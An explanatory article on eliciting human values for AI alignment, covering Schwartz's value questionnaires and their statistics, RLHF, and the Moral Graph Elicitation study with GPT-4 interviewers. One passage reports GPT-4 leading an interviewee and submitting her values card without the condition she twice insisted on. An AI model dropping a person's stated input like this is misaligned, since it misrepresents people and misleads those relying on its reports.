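# Implicit and explicit ways of eliciting human values for AI alignment

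## What it means to elicit values with or without asking

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and care about. An assistant that books someone's travel, sorts her mail or negotiates on her behalf needs to know something about what she cares about, and *value elicitation* is the general name for finding this out. The obvious way is to ask, with a questionnaire or an interview. The alternative is to infer it from what people say and do while doing something else, such as making up a story, playing a game, chatting or setting up a phone. Psychologists used both approaches long before they were applied to AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from psychology.

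### One person, one value, four records

Suppose that Ines, a nurse, cares about privacy, and that four researchers set out to discover this, each in a different way.

The first researcher gives Ines a questionnaire. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) recommends, for large surveys, a common format that presents a short portrait of a stranger and asks "How much like you is this person?" For example, a portrait might read, "It is important to her to decide who knows about her life." Ines ticks one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The researcher records her answer as a number, which is easy to compare with other people's but doesn't show whom she wants privacy from or what she would give up for it.

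An interviewer asks Ines about a time when somebody learned something she wanted to keep private. She describes a colleague who read her prescription aloud in the staff room. The transcript contains her reasons in her own words but no numbers, and somebody still has to read it and decide what it is evidence of.

A woman is playing a village doctor in a role-playing game, and the mayor offers her scarce medicine in exchange for her patients' records. She refuses. The resulting data are her choice, made under invented stakes, and whatever she had her character say. Her refusal could reflect a concern for privacy, loyalty to her patients, dislike of the mayor, or a wish for a more dramatic scene.

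The fourth researcher checks the app permissions log on the participant's phone, with her consent, and finds that eleven apps can see her location. She granted that access, and it has real consequences, but she may have done so by tapping through eleven pop-ups in a hurry.

The questionnaire and the log seem to contradict each other, although Ines has not lied. She may care about privacy from colleagues but hardly at all about privacy from companies. She may have been paying lip service to privacy when she ticked the box. Or privacy may not have crossed her mind while she was installing a weather app. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, gives some support to the last possibility. In the experiments she reviews, values affect judgments only when something brings them to mind. For example, people who valued loyalty and authority placed more trust in government when the subject was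 defence spending, but not when it was health care. Someone who cares deeply about privacy could therefore have a phone log that shows no sign of it.

### Values and preferences

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, lists five features of values on which he finds wide agreement. A value is a belief, concerns a desirable end state or way of behaving, applies across situations, guides how people choose and evaluate, and is ranked by importance relative to the person's other values. By these criteria, security and independence are values, while thirst and a liking for blue ties are not.

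A *preference* is a ranking of one option over another. When Ines refuses location access to a torch app, she shows that she prefers the app without access to the app with it. Concluding that "Ines values privacy" requires an inference, and survey researchers have long seen this kind of inference fail. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart sorted people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" by the goals they chose for their country. Schwartz reports that when Clarke and colleagues replaced one of those goals, "fighting rising prices", with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. People's answers therefore reflected the state of the economy as well as any deeper values. Schwartz also imagines someone who picks "protecting freedom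 of speech" as the country's most important goal. Most people who pick it are presumably tolerant and open-minded, but one might be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government.

Asking people about their values can still mislead. Schwartz concedes that people's ratings of their own values could be lip service, but he cites studies in which the ratings correlate with behaviour as his theory predicts, including voting, consumer purchases and choice of occupation. He also cites evidence from Finland and Israel that people who like to present themselves well do not rate values systematically higher. Oyserman is more doubtful. She counts social desirability (the wish to say what the questioner will approve of) among the standing weaknesses of such ratings, and she reports that questions remain about whether values cause anything. The two positions are closer than they look,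 because a rating can correlate with voting across thousands of people and still be a poor guide to what Ines will do with one pop-up.

### Two meanings of "implicit"

*Explicit elicitation* is any procedure that asks people to state or rate what matters to them. *Implicit elicitation* is any procedure that infers values from stories, role-play, talk or choices without asking for them. Both terms describe the procedure, but in psychology and ordinary speech "implicit" often describes something about the person. An implicit attitude, in that sense, is one that a person cannot report by introspection.

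*The Implicit Revolution* (Greenwald and Banaji, 2017) traces the ambiguity of "implicit" to memory research in the 1980s. In a typical experiment, people see the word BRAWN one day and the next day complete the fragment BRA_ _ with any five-letter word that fits. Those who saw BRAWN produce it more often than those who didn't. The test is indirect because nobody asks them to remember anything. Some researchers used "implicit" to mean that the test was indirect, and others used it to mean the unconscious memory they supposed was behind the result. Greenwald and Banaji, who did more than most to spread the term, endorse the first meaning but admit that they sometimes lapse into the second. They argue that neither direct nor indirect tests isolate one kind of mental process. If a teacher asks an American student to name the first president, the question is direct, but "George Washington" comes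 to mind without effort, and the student can no more observe how that happened than people in the experiment can observe how they came up with "brawn".

A procedure can avoid asking about something that the person could have reported. The best evidence comes from the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories. In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn pooled 17 replications of a study in which participants predicted their results for five pairs of social groups before taking the test. Their predictions followed the pattern of their results, with an average within-person effect of 0.44, where 0 would mean no relation. *Awareness and Calibration* reports a similar effect, 0.41, for tests about baked goods.

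How the participants managed this is in dispute. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* objects that the earlier tests all used familiar targets such as racial groups, about which people already know a great deal, so that a good prediction need not come from looking inward. The philosopher Jules Holroyd holds that people know their implicit attitudes only by observing their own behaviour, much as an acquaintance might. *A Patchier Picture Still* replies that nobody can observe behaviour that has not happened yet, and the participants made their predictions in advance. That reply is weaker than it sounds, since they had a lifetime of earlier behaviour to go on, and the paper itself stops short of a firm conclusion. For anyone building an assistant the practical upshot is much the same either way: the test did not ask, and people could have said a good deal if it had. (All of this concerns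 attitudes to groups and foods. Whether it carries over to values such as privacy is a further assumption.)

The reverse case is a direct question about something the person cannot report. Greenwald and Banaji retell an example from 1911, in which the psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient with amnesia who had to be introduced to him again every day. One day he pricked her with a pin as they shook hands. The next day she pulled her hand back, but when he asked her why, she could not connect it with anything he had done. With values, the failure is harder to spot because people seldom leave a questionnaire blank. If Ines cannot tell by introspection how much privacy matters to her, she will still tick a box, perhaps by recalling how she has behaved or by choosing what sounds right.

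Some definitions leave little room for values that operate unstated. Schwartz calls values "conscious goals", and Sagiv, Roccas and colleagues, in *Personal values in human life*, write that personal values reflect what people think and state about themselves. Oyserman, by contrast, allows that a value can be tied to a choice without anyone making the link explicit. Arguments over which measure has authority usually depend on this difference. If values are what people would state, an implicit procedure can at best recover the answer a question would have produced, and a mismatch counts against the inference. If values can operate unstated, a mismatch might mean that the implicit procedure found a value that asking missed.

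### Where interviews belong

A *semi-structured interview* has fixed opening questions and follow-ups that depend on the answers. It can fall almost anywhere between explicit and implicit elicitation. "What matters to you here?" asks about values directly. "Tell me about a time you moved house" asks only for a story, from which the interviewer, or a language model reading the transcript afterwards, may infer that the person values privacy. An interviewer can ask both within a minute, so "explicit" and "implicit" describe individual questions better than whole interviews.

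Even questionnaires vary in how explicitly they ask about values. Schwartz's portrait questionnaire doesn't tell respondents that values are its topic. They judge how similar a described stranger is to them, and the researcher infers their values from those judgments. Schwartz chose this direction of comparison because people asked to compare themselves to the stranger might think of their many other traits, fail to find them in the portrait, and overlook the value they share. The questionnaire and its 57-item revision, the PVQ-RR, are still near the explicit end because each portrait describes what someone finds important and respondents knowingly compare that person with themselves.

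### Why alignment research needs the distinction

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for making language models behave as people wish. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers raters will prefer, and its predictions become the score that the language model learns to maximise. RLHF is a form of implicit elicitation because the raters' values are inferred from their preferences between texts, though its users rarely describe it that way.

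*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment using a list of 13 questions, with two annotators for each paper. The review found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values, yet 90% treat values as measurable. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, and principles serve as the basis in 9%. In 91%, no group of people is identified whose values the system should follow. A few authors acknowledge this gap. The OpenAI team that trained GPT-3 with human feedback wrote that the procedure aligned the model with the preferences of particular people, mostly its own labellers and researchers, and not with human values in any broader sense.

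These percentages are only rough estimates. The reviewers started from four much-cited papers on learning from human feedback or training helpful assistants, and drew their sample from the 576 papers of 2016 to 2024 that cite them. Because RLHF uses preferences, such a sample will include many papers that use them, so the 82% probably overstates how common this is across the whole field. The sample also leaves out anything newer. The annotators also found their own questions hard. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22 out of a possible 1. It is therefore safe to say "most papers", but the 79% figure is imprecise.

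A second review, which began from a database search, had similar findings. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) analysed 172 papers, 85 of them in full, and found the definitions of value alignment diverse and often shallow, even though the screening favoured papers that at least attempted a definition.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses the term "preferentist" for the view that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should align with them. It argues that preferences leave out the content of values, which would explain why someone prefers one thing to another. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for models of value that can tell enduring values from fleeting preferences. In Ines's case, an assistant that learned only from her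 phone log would conclude that she likes to share her location, and might share it with her employer. An assistant that had only her questionnaire might block the map she needs to drive to a patient. These mistakes need different remedies, and choosing the right one requires knowing whether the assistant's picture of Ines came from something she stated or something a program inferred.

### How to tell whether a measure is any good

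*Reliability* is how consistent a measure's results are, across its items or when it is repeated later. The usual statistic for consistency across items is *Cronbach's alpha*, which usually lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when people answer the items meant to measure one thing more consistently. For example, alpha is high if Ines and everyone else each give similar answers to three privacy items. *Test-retest agreement* is how often people give the same answers when asked again later.

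*Validity* is how well a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Researchers check the measure against a *criterion*, which is an outcome such as later answers or observed behaviour. A measure can be reliable without being valid. The number of apps with access to Ines's location may stay the same for a year, yet it may reflect her phone's factory settings more than anything about her.

Reliability also limits how well two measures can agree with each other. *Classical Measurement Errors* explains reliability as the correlation between two parallel measurements of the same thing, which equals the square of the correlation between the observed scores and the true ones. A measure with reliability *a* therefore correlates with the truth at √*a*. Schmidt and Hunter (1999) give the general formula for two measures with reliabilities *a* and *b*:

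observed correlation = true correlation × √(*a* × *b*)

If both measures capture exactly the same value, their true correlation is 1, but the observed correlation can be expected to reach only √(*a* × *b*), the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.80 and a role-play score with a reliability of 0.60, that limit is about 0.69. An observed correlation of 0.55 would then be fairly strong, since dividing it by 0.69 puts the true correlation near 0.79. The same division would raise an observed correlation of 0.10 only to 0.14, so noise could not be the main reason for the disagreement.

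The ceiling is an expectation, not a hard limit. A small sample can exceed it by chance, and so can two measures whose errors are correlated, for instance because the same language model scored both. Alpha also tends to understate reliability, so a ceiling calculated from it may be somewhat too low.

Low reliability limits how strongly real questionnaires can correlate. Schwartz gave Israeli students his portrait questionnaire and an older one of his, in which people rate abstract values directly. For security, the two correlated at 0.67. The portrait items for security had an alpha of 0.64, so even a perfectly reliable measure could be expected to correlate with them at only 0.80. For tradition, the correlation was 0.50 and alpha was 0.37, which put the ceiling at about 0.61. Both questionnaires came from the same author and theory, and the same people answered them. A story or a phone log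 differs from a questionnaire much more than these two differ from each other.

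## Rating oneself on a values questionnaire

The PVQ-RR, the longer revision of the portrait questionnaire that Ines filled in, covers 19 values, and nine out of ten people finish it in four to eight minutes. AI researchers also use it to check other methods. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) compared its results with values that a language model had inferred from chat. They chose the questionnaire partly because they consider the values it measures fairly stable over a lifetime. If the questionnaire is wrong about someone, this kind of check may count a correct inference as a mistake.

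### Nineteen values in a circle

Schwartz derives values from three requirements of human survival: people must meet their biological needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups going. People represent these requirements to themselves as goals, and these goals are their values. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) expects people in every culture to recognise these values because everyone faces the same requirements.

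The main claim of Schwartz's theory is that values form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. A night out in an unfamiliar city, for example, can serve both stimulation and hedonism, but it does little for security. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. These four "higher-order values" contain the narrower ones, though hedonism, face and humility each sit on a border between two of them.

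The circle is a continuum, like a colour wheel, so it can be divided into as many values as is convenient. Schwartz began with ten and now distinguishes 19. The table lists the 19 with scores from *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021), a study of 53,472 people. A positive score means people in the typical group rate the value above their own average rating.

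| Higher-order value | Value | Goal | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction: thought | Developing one's own ideas | 0.58 |
| | Self-direction: action | Deciding what one does | 0.60 |
| | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | −0.11 |
| | Hedonism | Pleasure | 0.23 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards | 0.08 |
| | Power: dominance | Control over people | −1.40 |
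| | Power: resources | Control through wealth | −1.33 |
| Conservation | Face | Avoiding humiliation | 0.05 |
| | Security: personal | Safe surroundings | 0.28 |
| | Security: societal | A stable society | 0.32 |
| | Tradition | Keeping up customs | −0.72 |
| | Conformity: rules | Obeying laws and obligations | −0.26 |
| | Conformity: interpersonal | Not upsetting others | −0.16 |
| Self-transcendence | Humility | Accepting one's insignificance | −0.21 |
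| | Universalism: nature | Protecting the environment | −0.11 |
| | Universalism: concern | Justice for everyone | 0.50 |
| | Universalism: tolerance | Accepting people who differ | 0.37 |
| | Benevolence: caring | Helping those close to one | 0.79 |
| | Benevolence: dependability | Being trustworthy | 0.73 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the arrangement with multidimensional scaling, which turns correlations into a map. Two values lie close together on the map if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. On the map for all 49 groups combined, the 19 values appeared in exactly the predicted order. Most single-group maps resembled it, but those for Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly differed on one of the two dimensions.

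The researchers adjusted the ratings for each person's average before drawing the map. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, found that this adjustment makes such maps more circular, but that the circle also appears in unadjusted ratings.

### From 57 ratings to a profile

Three portraits measure each value. Those for power over resources describe people who find it important to have the power that money can bring, to be wealthy, and to own things that show their wealth. The published questionnaire has separate versions for men and women, but in neutral wording the second portrait would be "It is important to them to be wealthy". Respondents choose from six answers: "not like me at all" (1), "not like me" (2), "a little like me" (3), "moderately like me" (4), "like me" (5) and "very much like me" (6).

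Suppose Ines answers the wealth portraits with 5, 5 and 4, and her average over all 57 portraits is 4.20. Then:

raw score = (5 + 5 + 4) / 3 = 4.67

centred score = 4.67 − 4.20 = +0.47

Researchers call this subtraction *centring*. Suppose Ines's colleague Marek rates every portrait one point lower than she does. His raw wealth score is 3.67 and his overall average is 3.20, so his centred score is also +0.47. Their centred profiles are identical, even though Ines rated two of the wealth portraits "like me" and Marek rated the same two "moderately like me".

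Ines's score of +0.47 for power over resources puts wealth slightly above the average of her own values. It is unusually high compared with the groups in the table. Their median is −1.33, and only a quarter of them average above −0.99. The same score for benevolence (caring) would fall below the averages of three quarters of the groups. This comparison exaggerates how unusual Ines is, because individuals vary more than group averages do. An assistant choosing between two jobs for her mostly needs to know how her values rank against each other, but one asked what is distinctive about her also needs other people's scores.

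### What centring discards

Schwartz argues for centring mainly because behaviour depends on trade-offs. Someone who rates both tradition and stimulation at 5 still has to choose when they conflict, so he considers relative importance more useful than absolute importance. Centring also removes one kind of response style (a habit of answering that is unrelated to the content). If Marek simply avoids high numbers, subtracting his average corrects for it.

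But Marek may really care less about all 19 values. Borg and Bardi call the overall importance a person gives to values "value-guidedness" and argue that it can indicate, for instance, whether the person feels a sense of direction in life. In their five smaller samples, a person's average rating correlated at 0.978 or more with the first principal component, the dimension along which respondents' ratings differed most. Centring therefore removes nearly all the variation along that dimension.

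Centring the ratings can also change what a study seems to have found. Borg and Bardi cite a review in which power correlated with agreeableness, a personality trait, at −0.57 when researchers used centred ratings but at only −0.25 when they used raw ones. The two figures come from different studies, so some of the gap may be due to their samples. They also measure different relationships, because centred ratings show how much people care about power relative to everything else they value.

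In *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, Rudnev (2021) reviews explanations of the common component that centring removes from ratings, including response style, social desirability and overall motivation. He concludes that nobody has shown that any one of them fully accounts for it. In his simulation, centring tended to increase bias when the values themselves were positively correlated. Leaving ratings uncentred can also cause bias.

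For a single user, the dispute matters less than it might seem. Centring subtracts the same number from all of Ines's scores, so the gap between her wealth and security scores stays exactly as it was. It makes a difference only when someone compares her with Marek, or with herself at another time. A system that stores her average alongside the centred profile loses nothing. (Centring doesn't correct for every habit, either. If Ines spread her answers half as widely around the same average, her +0.47 would shrink to about +0.23 even if her priorities were the same.)

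### How consistently people answer

Across the 19 values, Schwartz and Cieciuch found an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.70. They treated 0.60 as the minimum, which is lenient but common for three-item scales. Fifteen values exceeded it in at least 41 of the 49 groups, but personal security did so in only 16 and humility in only four, with average alphas of 0.58 and 0.47. The higher-order values were much more reliable, averaging 0.84, because each combines answers to nine to 18 portraits. When researchers use the questionnaire to measure the ten original values, alpha averages 0.76, compared with 0.57 for the 21-item version that the European Social Survey used until recently.

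Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, when they gave a Chinese translation to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. Alphas ranged from 0.47 to 0.81 for the 19 values, with humility lowest again, and from 0.83 to 0.90 for the higher-order values. The alpha for personal security was higher than in the 49-group study, at 0.68, while those for dependability (0.55) and face (0.54) were low. More than half of the respondents whose age and sex are known were under 18, so the overall figures reflect teenagers more than Chinese adults.

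A low alpha isn't always a reason to discard a value. Three items that nearly paraphrase each other will produce a high alpha, and two of the wealth portraits are close to being paraphrases. Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that humility is too broad for three very similar sentences to capture, and that raising its alpha might mean measuring something narrower.

The alphas also describe raw scores, whereas researchers often interpret centred profiles. If some people agree with everything, they will answer any three portraits similarly, which raises alpha. Centring removes this tendency, so centred scores may be less reliable than the published alphas imply.

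Even at face value, an alpha of 0.70 leaves considerable uncertainty about one person. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between an observed score and the person's true one:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

If people's scores on a value had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error would be √0.30, or about 0.55. If Ines rated three other portraits of equal quality, her score could easily be near zero or near one instead of +0.47.

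Alpha is calculated from a single sitting, so it can't show whether people would answer the same way a month later. Neither Schwartz and Cieciuch nor Wang and colleagues gave the questionnaire to the same people twice, so these two large validations contain no test-retest figures. This is a problem for anyone who justifies using the PVQ-RR as a benchmark by saying that values are stable. Without those figures, the two studies also can't help decide when an assistant should ask Ines again.

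### Comparing people across cultures

Suppose that Ghanaian respondents rate tradition higher than German ones. Ghanaians may value it more, or the portraits may be easier to agree with in one language than in the other. A simple model of a single answer separates these possibilities:

answer = starting point + slope × value + error

*Configural invariance* means that the same portraits belong to the same values in every group. *Metric invariance* also requires equal slopes, which lets researchers compare correlations, such as the one between tradition and churchgoing, across countries. *Scalar invariance* also requires equal starting points. Without it, a difference between two countries' averages may come from the wording.

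In the 49 groups, Schwartz and Cieciuch found configural and metric invariance for three of the four higher-order sets of values, and came close for self-enhancement after adjusting the model. They did not find scalar invariance for any of the four. For self-transcendence, a fit index (1 is a perfect fit) fell from 0.953 to 0.947 when they required equal slopes, then by another 0.070, to 0.877, when they also required equal starting points. The largest drop they allowed was 0.010. Scalar invariance can be easier to find among fewer countries. An earlier study of eight Westernised countries found full or partial scalar invariance for ten of the 19 values in most of the countries.

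Metric invariance seems too weak a basis for comparing the *order* of values between cultures, though Schwartz and Cieciuch hold that it is enough. The order depends on average scores, and the starting points are part of every average. If a translation makes the tradition portraits unusually easy to endorse, tradition will rank too high for everyone who reads it. Centring doesn't help, because it subtracts the same amount from all of a person's scores. Societal security comes first in Wang and colleagues' Chinese ranking, whereas caring for those close to one comes first in the 49-group table. Some of that difference could come from the wording.

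There is evidence both for and against correcting for response styles. Borg and Bardi cite a study of people with little formal education in which the expected five personality factors appeared clearly only after the researchers corrected each person's ratings for that person's average rating. They also cite a longitudinal study in which the researchers advise against such corrections, because response styles overlap with personality and values. For example, someone who agrees with every portrait out of politeness may be showing how much they value conformity.

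The questionnaire also works less well in some places, and correcting for individual averages won't fix this. In countries with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, respondents distinguished less sharply between achievement, dominance and wealth. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less where resources are scarce.

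### Do the ratings predict behaviour?

Much of the evidence comes from people who report both their values and their behaviour. The European Social Survey, for instance, includes portraits and also asks how often respondents attend religious services and meet friends. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, introduced the 19 values and checked them in 15 samples from ten countries, with 6,059 people. Each value had its own pattern of correlations with outside variables, but the study's main test of prediction concerned beliefs, which are less direct evidence of behaviour than reported attendance at religious services.

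The theory predicts that if tradition has the highest correlation with religiosity, the correlations should fall steadily in both directions around the circle, down to hedonism. Schwartz reports that correlations usually follow this pattern. A habit of agreeing with everything could not produce the pattern, since it would push all the correlations the same way. A wish to look devout might, because the same person could overstate how much they value tradition and how often they go to church, while understating how much they value pleasure.

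Comparing the ratings with observed behaviour would settle this more convincingly than comparing them with respondents' other descriptions of themselves. Neither of the two large validations includes observed behaviour. Schwartz cites studies of voting, purchases and occupations in support of his ratings. These come closer to measuring what people do, although researchers often learn how someone voted by asking them.

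Ratings can be informative even if they correlate weakly with a single observed act, because one act is an unreliable measure of what a person values. Ratings of personal security, for example, have an alpha of 0.58. If one decision about locking a door had a reliability of 0.30 as a measure of carefulness, the ratings could correlate with it at no more than √(0.58 × 0.30), or about 0.42. If a record of many such decisions had a reliability of 0.80, the maximum would be about 0.68. Ratings are therefore better suited to predicting a long run of choices than a single one.

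### Flattering answers and unclear portraits

The answer scale has four degrees of "like me" and only two of "not like me", partly because people tend to think they ought to have values. The extra "like me" options allow finer distinctions where most answers fall, but they don't make flattering answers more honest. Not naming values in the portraits may ease the pressure to give such answers, and the Finnish and Israeli evidence on self-presentation is somewhat reassuring.

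Centring doesn't correct for people who flatter themselves on only some values. If Ines rates all three caring portraits one point too high, her average over 57 portraits rises by only 3/57, or 0.05, so her centred score for caring still rises by 0.95. In the 49 groups, people put benevolence at the top and power at the bottom, which is also the order that most people would want others to see. They may well be telling the truth, but there is no way to confirm that from the questionnaire.

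Unclear wording is easier to fix. The old European Social Survey scale had two-sentence portraits, such as one of a person who values creativity and likes to do things in an original way. Anyone who matched only half the description had no good answer. The PVQ-RR uses one sentence per portrait, and the survey has since adopted this format. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's new 20-item scale, in which every portrait begins with "It is important to this person".

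Before the new scale went into use, interviewers discussed it with 21 people in Arabic, German and Russian. Most understood the portraits as intended, but several Ukrainian refugees asked whether they should answer as they were before the war or as they were now. Others wondered which country "the state" referred to. The designers added the word "now" to the instructions and told translators that the state meant the one where the respondent lives. These changes give everyone the same question but leave out a refugee's earlier priorities, which may matter a great deal when an assistant is helping her decide whether to return.

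### Values outside the list and outside the context

Privacy, which matters a lot to Ines, is not among the 19 values. She could express part of this concern through self-direction (deciding who knows what), part through personal security, and part through face, since her colleague embarrassed her by reading out her prescription. No score would combine these parts, and someone who has never thought about privacy could also score high on all three values.

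Schwartz has acknowledged this limit. In a 1994 passage quoted by de Wet (2022), he says that tests in 44 countries could not definitively show his ten values to be exhaustive, though the ten could accommodate virtually every item on the lists he had collected from different cultures. Nine more values were later added to the circle, most of them by subdividing the original ten. Because the circle is a continuum, he can reply that a concern such as privacy lies somewhere on it even if it has no name. This defends the theory well but the questionnaire less well, because it is much easier to fit privacy into a category afterwards than to recover it from the category's score. Rival lists differ too. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* compares the PVQ-RR with a survey of 18 values grouped into six types, one of which covers social values such as belonging. Adding a few portraits about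 privacy would help Ines, but someone would have to know beforehand that they were needed.

The portraits deliberately leave out context, in keeping with Schwartz's definition of values. He accepts that people's priorities in a particular setting may vary around their general ones, and he suggests changing the instructions to study values at work or in the family. Ines could then answer once as a nurse, once as a friend and once as the owner of a phone. That would take 171 ratings and perhaps 12 to 24 minutes, but it would not show what she would give up for privacy in any of these roles.

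## Interviews by a language model about one dilemma at a time

An interviewer can start from one situation, rather than life in general as a questionnaire does, and keep asking until the person has explained what matters to her in it. This would suit Ines, whose concern for privacy seems to depend on who is looking. Human interviewers are expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed a method called *Moral Graph Elicitation* and tried it with 500 Americans. The interviews were only the first step, because they wanted to collect values from a whole population and turn them into a guide for training a model.

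### Values as policies of attention

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that words such as "justice" and "family" are too vague to judge a model's behaviour by. They start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's view of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Both are criteria, but only intimacy counts as a value, because she cherishes it for its own sake.

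A person's *attentional policy* is what she looks for when choosing. On this account, a value is a set of such policies that people often use together in one kind of choice and regard as part of living well. A *values card* describes a value with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of things to attend to.

Honesty, for example, is divided into several cards. One person who values honesty watches for doubts about the methods behind her claims, another for phrasings that a listener could misread, and a third for a bodily sense that she doesn't fully endorse what she is saying. All three would agree with a questionnaire item about being honest.

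This meaning of "value" is narrower than the usual one, which applies across situations. Ines might have one card for the staff room, where she notices who is within earshot, and none for installing apps. The extra detail makes people harder to compare, though. A card contains no score, so nobody could tell from two cards whether Ines cares about privacy more than Marek does.

### From a slogan to a card

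Each participant chose one of three divisive prompts that a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework. In the third, a user asks which weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 conducted the interviews and began by asking what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

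People often answer such a question with a rule or a slogan, so GPT-4 had instructions for finding the value behind it. It could ask what they pay attention to in similar choices, what good thing the rule protects, when they had lived by the value, or whom they admire for living by it.

One woman who chose the abortion prompt began by calling abortion murder and saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want. GPT-4 asked for a personal story, and she cited the commandment against killing. When GPT-4 asked again, she said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant, and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She remembered how scared she had been and that she had not fully considered the outcome. She said that she had since matured in her faith and now thought about how others would feel. After further questions, she said that the Bible would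 guide a Christian in almost any circumstance.

GPT-4 turned this into a card titled "Religious Adherence". According to the card, ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It should attend to situations where those beliefs guide decisions, to "feelings of loyalty and blessing", to actions that fit the beliefs, and to the consequences of not adhering to them.

GPT-4 did well to get from "murder" to a pregnancy scare in two questions, but the card contains little of what the interview revealed. It omits her fear and her concern for how others would feel, and it includes loyalty and blessing, which appear nowhere in her answers. GPT-4 also led her by asking whether consulting the Bible made her more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she agreed in almost the same words.

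She also had an objection. She accepted the card only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 replied that the card concerned her own interactions with ChatGPT. She repeated the condition, GPT-4 repeated the reassurance, and when she said "Yes but only with fellow Christians", it thanked her and submitted the card without the condition. This was probably the most definite thing she said about how an AI should behave. The reassurance is also hard to square with the purpose of the exercise, which was to build one shared guide to a model's behaviour. (Her opening answer was the one rated most ideological among those to the abortion prompt, so other interviews may have gone more smoothly.)

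### From cards to a graph

Before showing anyone a new card, the program searched for an existing one with nearly the same list of things to attend to. If GPT-4 classified the two cards as expressing the same value, the participant saw the existing card and rated how well it fitted. This merging left 85 distinct values from the trial.

Participants then each read three short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and voted on whether that person had become wiser. In one story, the narrator believes in discipline and forces himself through routines until he learns from a chat about astronomy that he gets further, with less strain, by following his curiosity. Curiosity counts as wiser than discipline in a given context if a person who learns to choose by curiosity no longer needs discipline there, either because curiosity gets at what was important about discipline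 all along or because it balances discipline against something else that matters.

When a majority agreed, the graph gained an arrow from discipline to curiosity, labelled with the context "when motivation is an issue". The finished graph had 100 arrows. To find the winning value for each context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages by their links. If some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the votes for A also count in D's favour, even though nobody compared D with B.

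They argue that this lets expertise gain influence without anyone having to appoint experts. A prompt identified 60 conversations in which the participant had had an abortion or considered one, and "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in them. As votes accumulated, it climbed to the top of the PageRank order for the abortion prompt but slipped slightly in a plain count of votes. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it concerns one value in one scenario, and only 22% of those 60 conversations, or about 13, produced that card.

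The woman's "Religious Adherence" ended up in a branch about religion. The winner there was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with her faith and her conscience.

GPT-4 also wrote the stories, and its instructions were to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The votes may therefore partly measure how persuasive GPT-4 was. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave measuring it to later work. They are also reassured that the graph contains only one small cycle, in which people ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. But GPT-4 chose which changes to write about and in which direction, so the lack of other cycles could partly result from those choices. Writing every story in both directions and checking whether the votes reverse would separate the participants' opinions from the effect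 of GPT-4's writing.

### What the 500 participants accepted

The sample matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation, and the median participant finished in 15 minutes. The process produced a values card for 97% of participants, and 89.1% felt well represented by it. Participants thought their value had ended up in a fair position in 89% of cases. People whose opening answers sounded like slogans felt as well represented as everyone else.

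Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, on Polis, a platform where users submit statements and vote on those of other users. Anthropic had used Polis to collect public principles for a chatbot. Participants rated Moral Graph Elicitation higher than Polis on every relevant follow-up question.

The paper describes the 89% figure in two ways. According to the main text, participants saw their value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value's position was fair. According to an appendix, 89% of those whose value had lost endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The appendix makes a much stronger claim, because participants can accept that their value lost fairly and still think the winning value is worse.

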